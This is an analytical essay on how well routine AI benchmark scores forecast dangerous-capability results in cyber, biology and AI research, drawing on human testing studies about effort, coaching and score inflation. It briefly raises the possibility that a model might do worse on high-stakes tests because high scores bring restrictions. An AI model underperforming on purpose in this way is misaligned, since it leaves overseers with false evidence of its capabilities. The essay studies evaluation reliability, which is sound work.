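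By the spring of 2026 the gap had narrowed. AISI's main range is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview, the model completed an average of 22 steps and became the first to finish the whole range, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It also succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level single tasks. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

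With ten attempts each, the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could easily be luck, since two equally good versions would show a gap at least that large about 37 per cent of the time. But the later version was probably stronger, because it also finished AISI's second range in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. If a developer runs its routine benchmarks on one version and releases another, its forecasts may therefore not hold for the version it releases.

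The step from an average of 16 to an average of 22 looks modest, whereas the step from never finishing to finishing three times in ten does not. Long tasks have this effect in general, and a simple model explains it. Suppose that an operation has 32 steps, that the model has the same chance *p* of succeeding at each one, independently of the others, and that it cannot retry. The chance of completing the operation is then

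*p*³²

A model with a 90 per cent success rate per step completes the whole operation 3 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step it does so 19 per cent of the time, and at 98 per cent, 52 per cent of the time. All three models would appear close to saturating a routine test of single steps. The second and third differ by 3 points on such a test, which is less than the median error of BenchPress, the method for filling in missing benchmark scores. An ordinary error in forecasting the routine score is therefore enough to make a model that completes the operation about a fifth of the time look like one that completes it about half the time.

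One can also calculate the success rate per step from the completion rate. Completing 3 attempts in 10 corresponds to 96.3 per cent per step, and completing 6 in 10 corresponds to 98.4 per cent. A gain of about two points on a single-step benchmark, which few developers would consider important, would therefore double the completion rate.

If every step were equally likely to succeed, an average of 22 completed steps would imply that 46 per cent of attempts finish. Mythos Preview finished 30 per cent of its ten attempts. That is too few attempts to conclude much from the difference, but it would be expected if some of the later steps are harder. Recovering from mistakes raises the completion rate. If a model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time notices each failure and can try once more, its success rate per step rises to 99 per cent and its completion rate rises from 3 to 72 per cent. A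 benchmark that records only the first answer does not measure this ability to notice and recover, which may matter more than the benchmark score on a long task.

### Biology: written answers and laboratory work

The routine predictors in biology are written tests, and models do very well on them. One is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology laboratories. The best model in its original study outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists. On AISI's open-ended biology questions, the leading models of 2025 beat people with relevant doctorates by up to 60 per cent. The high-stakes question, however, is whether a model enables a novice to do something dangerous that the novice could not have done without it. OpenAI's High threshold in biology, for example, refers to this kind of help.

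Two experiments with human participants come closer to that question, and at first sight they disagree.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult computer-based biology problems from eight benchmarks. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. They worked with either the internet alone or the internet and several leading models. Ten participants without a science background alternated between the two conditions, while the other 47, who had technical training, stayed in one.

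Models raised the average score on the Virology Capabilities Test from 5.1 per cent to 27.7 per cent, above the 22.2 per cent that experts scored without them. The paper's headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is best read as an odds ratio, because its interval (2.63 to 6.87) is given as one. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so an accuracy of 5 per cent means odds of about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18 per cent. This fits the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report, about 5 per cent without models and over 17 per cent with them, which means accuracy was about three and a half times as high with models.

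On the benchmark with the longest virology problems, however, novices showed no gain. They scored 53 per cent with models and 58 per cent without, a difference that could be chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect the models didn't help because everyone had been given the key scientific paper, which removed much of the work of finding information. An error in the instructions and some refusals by the models also make the result hard to interpret.

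The second experiment, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions, where they used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

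The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). Before the trial, a panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 per cent for the group with models and 12 per cent for the internet-only group. Both forecasts were too high, so part of the panel's mistake was underestimating how hard the laboratory work is for any beginner.

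The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the 2.25 that the forecasters expected but excludes a benefit as large as the one on the computer tasks. The odds ratio of 4.16 on those tasks would have raised a success rate of 6.6 per cent to about 23 per cent, a ratio of 3.4. The trial is therefore compatible with models giving no help or doubling the success rate, but it is evidence against assuming that the benefit in the laboratory is as large as on the computer tasks.

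The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Participants in the first had to submit a correct answer, while those in the second had to keep cells alive, choose the right materials from an inventory and repeat procedures until they worked. Text is a poor way to learn some of this, and both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. Participants in both studies were offered models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so weaker models in the laboratory do not explain the difference in results.

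As the chain calculation implies, small gains can also disappear from a final completion rate. Participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In cell culture, 69 per cent of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. After the trial, the researchers pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These results most likely reflect a modest benefit.

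Users do not get the full benefit of a model's abilities. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat novices who were using models. On LAB-Bench, a set of laboratory questions, the models alone scored 60.5 per cent and the assisted novices 42.2 per cent. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the participants with models never uploaded an image. Models also frequently gave wrong genetic sequences for one of the tasks, an error that a beginner would struggle to notice. A benchmark score measures how well a model answers questions written by experts, not how well a beginner can question the model or judge its answers.

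Some evidence from AISI points the other way. It found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol if they used a model, which is close to the result for computer tasks. It also reports that in its internal studies novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link between use and success. AISI gives no success rates for its laboratory studies and does not say how novices did without a model, so the randomised trial deserves more weight for now.

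The trial ran from June to August 2025. Participants got access to GPT-5 only at the start of the seventh week, and models have improved considerably since then. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much a model of late 2026 would help a novice. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, because better tools and more practised users could also change the outcome.

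A single trial cannot establish how well biology benchmarks predict laboratory results. Participants could switch freely between models, so the trial gives only one laboratory result for a whole generation of models. Testing whether a higher benchmark score means more help in the laboratory would require repeating the trial with a weaker or stronger generation. The evidence does show that a model's above-expert score on a written test does not imply expert-level results for the person using it. Benchmarks may still rank models correctly by how much the models help users.

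### AI research: predicting time horizons

In AI research, enough models have both routine scores and a high-stakes result to calculate a correlation. The high-stakes result is METR's time horizon, which works much like AISI's but covers software. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, describes the 228 hand-designed software tasks used to calculate it, each with an estimate of how long a professional engineer would need. A model's horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. GPT-4's was 4 minutes.

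The predictor is the general index of Ho and colleagues. They assume that each model has a single level of capability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. A model's score on the benchmark is then

*score = σ(α(C − D))*

where *σ* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If *α* is large, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of the questions to answering most of them. Ho and colleagues estimated all these values together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because every benchmark is on the same scale, they could compare models that had never taken the same test.

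They then fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60 per cent of the models for which METR had published a horizon, and tested the line on the rest. The index explained 85 per cent of the variance (R² = 0.85). GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, explained 75 per cent on its own. The median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62 per cent. FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, reached 97 per cent, but with only about ten models, a figure that high can easily be a coincidence.

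SWE-bench Verified was a worse predictor than all of these, although its software repairs resemble METR's tasks more closely than science questions do. Its R² was negative, which means that the line fitted to it made larger errors than guessing the average horizon would have. One reason may be that some developers put more effort into this benchmark than others. Claude models tended to score higher on it than their general capability would suggest, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower.

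An R² of 0.85 is high but leaves a sizeable error in hours. Suppose the horizons of the models in the sample typically differ from the average by a factor of five. The index leaves √0.15, or 0.39, of that spread unexplained on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of about 1.9. A model forecast to have a two-hour horizon could well have a true horizon of one hour or almost four. The ten best models in the paper were within about 0.2 units of one another on the index, so their forecasts differed by a factor of roughly 2.1 at most. That is hardly more than the typical error, so the index would not reliably show which of those models had the longest horizon.

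The test was also easier than a real forecast. Ho and colleagues fitted the line to a random 60 per cent of the models, which could include models released after the ones it had to predict. A developer forecasting results for a new model has only older models to use. Since both capability and horizons have risen steeply over time, some of the 85 per cent also reflects release date, the common cause that strengthens correlations between ordinary benchmarks.

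The researchers tested the forecast by extending the index's trend from September 2024 as if they had no later data. It slightly underestimated progress over the next year, during which reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived. The researchers chose that date because it was the worst possible one for the forecast, so a slight underestimate is a fairly good result. But a new training method, such as the one behind reasoning models, might also bring a dangerous ability earlier than the trend predicts.

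If AI systems began to automate AI research, AI progress in general would probably speed up, and a developer's routine scores might show it. Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting such a speed-up on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38 per cent of the simulations in which nothing had changed. They recommend using it to flag cases that need a closer look, and the false-alarm rate is too high for it to do much more.

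Both measures are only indirect evidence of danger. The index reduces a model to a single number and inherits the errors of the benchmarks it combines. Time horizons have a more intuitive unit, but they describe success only on METR's tasks. A model with a ten-hour horizon on those tasks does not necessarily complete half of all ten-hour jobs, and Marcus points out that the tasks cover only software and that 50 per cent is a low standard of reliability. Extending the measure to other work is expensive because people have to be timed doing it. *BRIDGE* (2026), which tries to estimate human times from models' results instead, notes that METR's method needs a separate human study for each benchmark. Research also involves deciding which experiments are worth running, which well-specified software tasks do not test, so predicting a model's time horizon accurately is not enough to predict whether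 it can automate AI research.

### Why thresholds are harder to predict than scores

Forecasts made before the results are known are the fairest test, and one set covers both cyber and AI research. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted in February 2025 how well the best models would do on three benchmarks in January 2026. They extended the trend in the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert the predicted rating into a benchmark score.

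Where they could, they made two forecasts, one for a simple harness and one for the best public harness and prompts. The forecasts were 54 and 87 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, and 55 and 66 per cent on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. For RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, they made a single forecast of 0.73, where 1 is the level of a human expert.

The first two forecasts differ by 33 points, which is more than most forecasting errors. There was already a similar gap when the paper appeared, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring about 33 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with the simple harness and 62 per cent with the best public one. Anyone who checks these forecasts therefore needs to use results from the matching setup. A score of 75 per cent would be 21 points above the first forecast and 12 points below the second, so one could conclude that progress was either faster or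 slower than expected.

Pimpale and colleagues tested the method on older data, training it on earlier models and predicting the scores of later ones on six question-and-answer benchmarks. For the leading models, the typical error was 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 points when scores were predicted directly from the release date, so using the general rating made the predictions somewhat more accurate. But some of these predictions were only two months ahead, and none involved agents, the systems that carry out long tasks with tools. The typical error for a Cybench forecast made almost a year ahead is therefore probably at least 9.5 points.

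Uncertainty is greater in forecasts of when a score will cross a threshold. Pimpale and colleagues also estimated when a model would first reach the expert level on RE-Bench. Their best guess was December 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Their best guess for a score of 90 per cent on Cybench with the best setup was also December 2026, with an interval from April 2026 to April 2029. An error of a few points in the forecast score can shift the forecast date by years if scores are rising slowly near the threshold.

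For a single model, forecast error matters most near the threshold. Suppose a routine benchmark predicts a cyber score with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points, and new safeguards are necessary at a score of 40. The chance that the model is really above the threshold is about one in 700 if the forecast is 25, but 34 per cent if the forecast is 38. If the threshold is completing a long operation, as on a cyber range, even a standard deviation of 5 points on the individual steps would cover everything from near-certain failure to probable success.

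A developer that uses routine scores as a screen has to turn all this uncertainty into a yes or a no. Suppose that 10 per cent of models are dangerous, that the screen catches 80 per cent of those, and that it correctly clears 90 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Sent for deeper tests | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not dangerous | 90 | 810 | 900 |
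| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Of the 830 models the screen clears, 20 (2.4 per cent) are dangerous. A cleared model is about a quarter as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random, and the developer avoids 83 per cent of its expensive assessments. But the screen also misses a fifth of the dangerous models. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a dangerous model could do before somebody noticed the mistake.

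The 2.4 per cent also assumes that dangerous models are rare, which may not be true among the most capable models. If half of those were dangerous and the screen worked as well, it would clear 100 dangerous models and 450 harmless ones, so 18 per cent of the cleared models would be dangerous. The screen would probably work less well, because leading models have similar routine scores and are hard to tell apart. A company that measured its screen on models of every size and then relied on it for its newest model would be overconfident for both reasons.

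A developer needs to run the full assessment on some of the models its screen clears to estimate what share of dangerous models the screen catches, whether that is 80 per cent or some other figure. If it fully assesses only the models the screen flags, it will find the false alarms but not the dangerous models that the screen missed.

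## How students prepare for a test, and how models do

For decades, schools and testing companies have compared results on tests that count with results on tests that don't, sometimes for the same people. Their findings bear on two of the four premises. Students who don't try on a practice test violate premise 4 (equal effort), and students who have drilled on old tests violate premise 2 (no distortion by rehearsal). The findings may not carry over to models, but researchers have tested some of them directly in experiments on models.

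### Effort when nothing depends on the score

*Low Examinee Effort in Low-Stakes Assessment* (Wise and DeMars, 2005) reviewed a dozen studies that compared more and less motivated test-takers. The more motivated groups scored 0.59 standard deviations higher on average, which is the distance from the 50th to the 72nd percentile. Some of that difference may be because able students also tend to be more motivated, so experiments that pay a random half of the participants are better evidence.

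Duckworth and colleagues (2011), in *Role of Test Motivation in Intelligence Testing*, pooled experiments of this kind and found that rewards raised IQ scores by 0.64 standard deviations, or almost ten points. That estimate is probably too high, since Bates and Gignac (2022) ran three randomised trials with adults and estimated an effect about a quarter as large.

In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to differences between countries. They gave pupils in two American and four Shanghai high schools 25 mathematics questions from past editions of PISA, the international comparison of school systems (trial registration, Gneezy, 2018). They paid a random group in each country according to their results, but told them about the money only just before the test, so it could not have made them study more. American pupils did substantially better when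 paid, while Shanghai pupils did not. Both groups in Shanghai still got almost twice as many questions right as the paid Americans, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news site. Low effort therefore explains part of the gap between the countries, but most of it remained when the Americans were paid.

The closest human counterpart to a low-stakes and a high-stakes evaluation comes from the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. In autumn 2001, people who had just finished the exam saw an invitation to take one more section for research. *Differential performance in high vs. low stakes tests* (Schlosser, Neeman and Attali, 2019) compares how the same people performed with high and low stakes. It covers 8,232 American volunteers who had the normal time limit and closely resembled American test-takers in general. The extra section had the same kind of questions as the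 real one, but a notice told volunteers that it would not affect their official score. It still had small stakes, because the 100 people who did best relative to their own exam result would each receive $250.

The gaps between groups were mostly smaller in the extra section:

| Gap between group averages, in standard deviations | Real exam | Extra section |
|---|---|---|
| Men above women, quantitative | 0.55 | 0.30 |
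| Men above women, verbal | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| White above Black, quantitative | 1.1 | 0.63 |
| White above Hispanic, quantitative | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Asian above white, quantitative | 0.51 | 0.55 |

If men's and women's scores follow bell curves of equal width, a gap of 0.55 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen man outscores a randomly chosen woman 65 per cent of the time. With a gap of 0.30, the figure is 58 per cent. An admissions office that had only scores from the extra section would therefore misjudge how applicants would rank in the real exam.

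Schlosser and colleagues attribute part of the change to effort, since men and white test-takers tried less hard than others once the score no longer counted. They found no evidence that test anxiety explained the change. The extra section always came last, so tiredness probably lowered scores as well, but that would change the gaps only if some groups tired more than others.

In both the PISA and GRE experiments, the response to stakes differed between groups, so stakes can change rankings as well as scores. Models could also differ in how they respond, and then the average effect across models would not be enough to correct a forecast for any one of them. People tend to do worse when nothing depends on the result, whereas the worry about models is that they might do worse when a lot depends on it, because a high score can lead to restrictions. The human studies therefore can't be used to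 predict which way a model's score would move.

### Coaching and score inflation

*Score inflation* is a rise in test scores beyond any rise in the ability the test is meant to measure. The education researcher Daniel Koretz has studied it since the early 1990s. His 1991 paper with colleagues, *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement*, describes a school district that replaced one mathematics test with another. Average scores among eight- and nine-year-olds fell by about half a school year, then recovered over the next few years as teachers got used to the new test. When the researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, the sample scored about half a school year lower than pupils had in the test's last year of use. During the recovery, pupils had improved at the test their teachers were preparing them for, but not at mathematics overall.

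Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) found a similar pattern in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* In the 1990s, scores on the Texas state test, which the state used to rate its schools, rose quickly. Scores on NAEP, a national test with no consequences for schools, rose much less. The gap between white pupils and pupils of colour shrank on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP.

Score inflation doesn't require cheating. A test covers only a sample of a subject, and a teacher who has seen several years of tests knows which topics and question types recur. Time spent on those raises the score more than it raises knowledge of the whole subject. A second test that samples the subject differently will not show the extra gain.

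In both cases, scores were inflated on the test with consequences, and a test without consequences served as the check. With AI models the pattern may be reversed, because developers usually gain more from a high score on a routine benchmark than on a dangerous-capability test. Scores are likely to inflate wherever whoever prepares the test-takers gains from a high score, even if the public has nothing at stake.

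### Practice tests as forecasts

Many students use practice tests to estimate how they will do in a real exam. *Exploring AI-Enabled Test Practice, Affect, and Test Outcomes in Language Assessment* (Burstein, Cardwell and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest recent studies of practice tests. Its authors work at Duolingo, which sells an English test that many universities accept from foreign applicants. Duolingo also offers a free practice version with the same types of task, a separate pool of questions and an estimated score range. The study covers 25,969 people who took the official test for the first time in September 2023.

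| Practice tests taken | Average official score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 108.5 |
| 1 | 112.4 |
| 2–3 | 112.3 |
| 4–6 | 111.1 |
| 7 or more | 108.6 |

People chose how often to practise, and those with weak English had more reason to keep going. That could explain why the table seems to show that a little practice helps and a lot is useless. If every practice test added one point, people who took seven would have started at about 101.6, far below the 108.5 of those who took none, and the two groups would still have ended up with almost the same average. Burstein and colleagues accept that their findings are not causal and suggest that heavy users may have been less proficient to begin with.

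The study also asked people whether they thought they had achieved the score they wanted. Among those who had taken one practice test, people who said yes averaged 113.8 and people who said no averaged 105.6. Among those who had taken seven or more, the averages were 108.6 and 108.3. This last group was more confident (91 per cent said yes, compared with 83 per cent), but their confidence hardly predicted their scores.

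Establishing predictive validity would require knowing how closely practice scores matched official ones, which Burstein and colleagues do not report. Predicting official scores from practice scores is also easier than the forecasting AI developers have to do. The practice and official tests have the same format, and the people in the study who practised did so within 60 days of the official test. A developer usually has to forecast the result of one kind of test from the results of another.

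### What a student does and a model does not

Students learn from taking practice tests, but a released model usually does not, because answering questions does not change its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It stays the same however many benchmark questions it answers, unless it has a memory that persists between sessions or its developer updates it. Students also prepare for a particular exam over weeks or months, whereas a model's preparation is over before the test begins.

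When a model takes a practice test, the developer is the one who learns from it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe how researchers run the same benchmarks repeatedly during development to compare versions of a model and choose which one to release. The results also influence what developers try to improve.

Selection alone can inflate a score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a model's score can change by 1 to 3 points between runs, even with identical prompts. Suppose a developer has ten equally able versions of a model, whose scores each vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, and releases the one that scores highest. On average, that version's score will be about 3 points above its true level. A student who took ten practice papers and reported only the best score would gain in the same way. This gain comes from luck, so it disappears on the next test. If the versions do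 differ in ability, selection also tends to pick a better one, and less of the gain is due to luck.

Models can also memorise far more than students. A diligent student might learn a few hundred sample answers. Language models train on text from much of the public web, where benchmark questions and their answers circulate, so a model can absorb thousands of them without anyone intending it. Developers can search training data for benchmark questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 benchmark questions for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. The questions included those in Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. A search like this can find copied questions, but even if it finds none, the model may still have had a lot of practice at command-line work.

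Anxiety and tiredness are much less of a problem for models than for students. In the Duolingo study, over 70 per cent of people said they had felt anxious during the official test, however much they had practised. A model normally starts every question from the same state, so it doesn't tire as the test goes on. It may do worse late in a single long task, as the record of its earlier steps grows, but the same would happen in a routine test of the same length.

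A developer can also make as many identical copies of a model as it likes, which allows cleaner experiments than are possible with people. The GRE volunteers had to take the extra section after the real exam, so the researchers could not fully separate the effect of lower stakes from that of tiredness. With a model, a tester can give the same questions to two sets of copies, tell only one set that the result has consequences, and attribute any difference beyond chance to that statement. However, the copies share every weakness, so a tester who studies a thousand of them learns almost nothing about how models in general respond.

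The comparison between students and models is least certain when it comes to motivation. Students usually know what an exam is for and want to do well, but a model may not recognise that it is being tested. Experiments on models are needed to find out whether telling a model the consequences of a test changes its performance.

### Training to the test task

The analogy with students holds best for coaching, since practice on a known format raises scores for both students and models. For models, this practice can begin with the choice of training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) presents a method for choosing which web documents to train a model on. It measures how similar each document in a sample of 10 million is to benchmark questions, then trains a small program to predict that similarity for the billions that remain. The developer keeps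 the documents with the highest predicted similarity. Even the top-ranked documents resemble the questions only moderately, so the method is more like a tutor choosing the library books closest to an exam than like copying the questions.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much difference training to the test task makes. They took 56 models that had not yet had the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. From about that date, developers' reports begin to mention practices such as adding exam-style questions to the training data. The researchers then fitted this equation to the models' scores on the MMLU knowledge test, which is multiple-choice, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

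*A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε*

Here *A* is the model's accuracy, *C* is the computation used to train it, *r* is the accuracy of random guessing and *ε* is noise. Scores stay at the guessing level until log *C* reaches *c*, and then rise at a rate of *α*. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the average lead of newer models over older ones trained with equal computation. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

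Next, the researchers trained every model on the same practice material. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models improved a lot and newer ones only a little. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark, which could be due to chance.

Two further experiments support the explanation that newer models had already had more of this practice. In one, the researchers gave the practice material to only some of the older models, which then led the others by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. The lead disappeared when both groups were trained on the material.

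The other experiment changed only the format. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, usually test which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question, without listing the options for it. Newer models had almost no lead on either benchmark in this format, but they led by 12 and 11 points when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. The reverse change to MMLU cut their lead from 7 points to less than 1. Newer models were mostly better at multiple choice, since they should have led in both formats if they had memorised the answers or known more.

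The mathematics result is harder to interpret. Working through 600,000 problems is a reasonable way to learn mathematics, so the practice may have taught the older models some. If so, the newer models' lead would come from similar training but would still reflect better mathematical ability. A forecast should depend on whether the gain also appears on other tests that need the same ability. Better multi-step reasoning might help a model carry out a cyberattack, but being better at multiple-choice questions probably wouldn't.

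Suppose a developer has found from older models that each extra point on GSM8K goes with an extra half point on a cyber test. If 19 points of its new model's GSM8K score come from practice with the format, the forecast cyber score will be 9.5 points too high. Near a threshold, this error could lead the developer to run an in-depth assessment that the model didn't need.

Lack of practice can cause the opposite error, making models look less capable than they are. On MMLU, models scored no better than chance until their training used about 10²² operations. After practice on 64,000 questions, models with only about a twentieth as much training scored above chance. Few developers are likely to have prepared their models for the format of a new dangerous-capability test, so a score near zero may partly reflect unfamiliarity, and a little training could raise it sharply.

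### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers think a ban would be futile for models too, because nobody can reliably detect what a model has trained on. They recommend giving every model the same preparation before the test.

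Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this on a larger scale, with 61 models and 24 benchmarks that each have their own practice questions. For each model and benchmark, they trained a copy of the model on the practice questions and tested it on the real ones, which took 1,464 copies in total. They then compared how well the benchmarks agreed on the models' ranking after this training with how well they agreed using the models' ordinary scores.

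They measured agreement with Kendall's *τ*, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With equal preparation, the average *τ* rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs. Ignoring ties, a *τ* of 0.52 means that two benchmarks put about 439 of these pairs in opposite orders, and a *τ* of 0.76 means about 220, so equal preparation removed about half of the disagreement.

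Agreement rose especially sharply for benchmarks that had seemed unusual. For NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Equal preparation also strengthened the general capability factor, the main dimension on which the models differed. It accounted for 70 per cent of the variance in ordinary scores and 86 per cent after training.

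This supports premise 1 (same ability) but counts against premise 2 (no distortion by rehearsal). The abilities behind different benchmarks seem to rise together more closely than raw scores show, because unequal preparation hides part of the relationship. Two routine tests can rank two models differently simply because one developer prepared for the first test and the other for the second.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a test that takes little compute can predict a model's score after training. They collected Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and forum posts from 2025, which none of the models could have seen, and measured how well each model predicted the text. For models without chatbot training, the ranking on this test agreed well with the benchmark rankings after equal preparation (*τ* = 0.78). For chatbots, the agreement was only 0.51, because chatbot training makes a model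 worse at predicting ordinary text while raising its benchmark scores. Outsiders often have access only to the chatbot, but a developer also has the earlier version and could run this test on it.

The models behind these results varied widely in ability. They ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (individual weights), and the main dimension on which they differed rises with the computation used in training. Agreement would probably be lower among models of similar ability, as it is for correlations between ordinary benchmarks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that unequal preparation changes rankings, but weaker evidence that equal preparation would rank this year's leading models correctly.

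The choice of practice material can also distort the comparison. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small mathematics model on four different sets of 1,000 examples. Its score on MATH-500, a test of competition-style mathematics, varied by more than 16 points depending on the set. Their own method needs no separate practice questions and has two stages:

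1. The model practises on one question from the benchmark, with the known answer as the standard, until it has learned the format.
2. It answers the remaining questions many times. Training rewards it whenever it gives the answer it gives most often, so the researchers never use the correct answers.

The method trains the model on the test itself, which could cause the very problem it is meant to solve. To check, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH-500 and found that they scored almost the same on that half as on the other.

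They then compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that other teams had trained further to improve its reasoning. In published scores, these versions led the original by an average of 27 points. After equal preparation, the lead almost disappeared. One exception, a version trained on answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept a consistent advantage. Some training therefore improves more than a model's familiarity with a test, and equal preparation can help identify it. Wang and Heckel used models far smaller than today's leading ones, so their results don't show how much of the difference between leading models comes from familiarity.

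### Preparation for a dangerous-capability test

When models are given equal preparation by training them before a test, their scores show what they could do with further training rather than what they can do as they are. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the skill can train it further, so the score after training is closer to what a capability threshold should depend on. If people can use the model only through the developer's website, the score without this extra training is more relevant, provided the testers used good prompts and tools.

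Train-before-test also needs practice questions and permission to train the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that many benchmarks no longer come with practice questions and that some companies do not easily allow outsiders to train their models. For dangerous abilities, the practice material can also be a risk, since a large set of worked answers on building weapons would itself be dangerous. Wang and Heckel's method does not need such a set, but the developer would still have to secure a copy of the model that is better at the dangerous task.

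### The developer and the model as one candidate

Someone could accept all this and still hold that we can learn little about models from research on students. A model doesn't study between tests or get nervous, and it may have no wish to do well. If so, none of the usual reasons for a gap between practice and exam results would apply to it.

These statements are all at least roughly true of the model alone, but most of the differences disappear if the developer and the model are treated together as the candidate. The developer prepares the model and has the most use for the test results. It runs a benchmark as a practice test, learns from the mistakes, adjusts the training and tries again with the next version. It has commercial reasons to want a high score, and it may prepare harder for tests that customers care about. This looks much like the position of a coached student, or of a Texas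 school whose rating depended on the state test.

In one respect, a model is easier to coach than a student, because its developer can train it on hundreds of thousands of practice questions, so score inflation could be larger for models than for students. Models' lack of anxiety matters less than it might seem, since Schlosser and colleagues did not find that anxiety explained the differences in their study.

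The comparison with a coached student fails because a student and a developer may want different results from the final exam. A student who practises for the GRE wants a high score on both the practice test and the real one, and practice helps with both. A developer may want a high score on the coding benchmark and a low one on the cyber test. Such a developer is more like a conscript who trains hard to win races for his club but would be happy to fail the army's medical. Even if the conscript doesn't cheat, his race times can be a poor forecast of the medical result because he prepared only for the races.

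Coaching for a routine test can also raise the high-stakes score. Training a model to repair software teaches it skills that are useful for breaking into software, so some of the preparation for a coding benchmark will raise the cyber result too. To correct a forecast for coaching, a developer would have to know how much of each gain comes from skills that transfer and how much comes from familiarity with the benchmark.

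## Scores on public tests compared with scores on fresh ones

Testers can check premise 2 (no distortion by rehearsal) by giving every model the same practice, but they must be able to train the models. A simpler check requires only permission to ask a model questions. The tester gives the model a public test and a *held-out test*, whose questions the developer has not seen and could not have trained on. If the tests are equally hard and cover the same material, a model whose public score reflects its ability should do about equally well on both.

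### Explaining a gap

A model may do worse on the held-out test because it saw the public questions in training (contamination). But its developer may instead have trained it on the same kind of question, or published only its best results, and the new questions may simply be harder. These explanations predict different results when someone repeats the public test or tries another kind of test:

| Explanation | Outsider repeats the public test | New questions of the same kind | Another kind of test of the same ability |
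|---|---|---|---|
| The model saw the questions in training | Still high | Lower | Lower |
| The model practised that kind of question | Still high | Still high | Lower |
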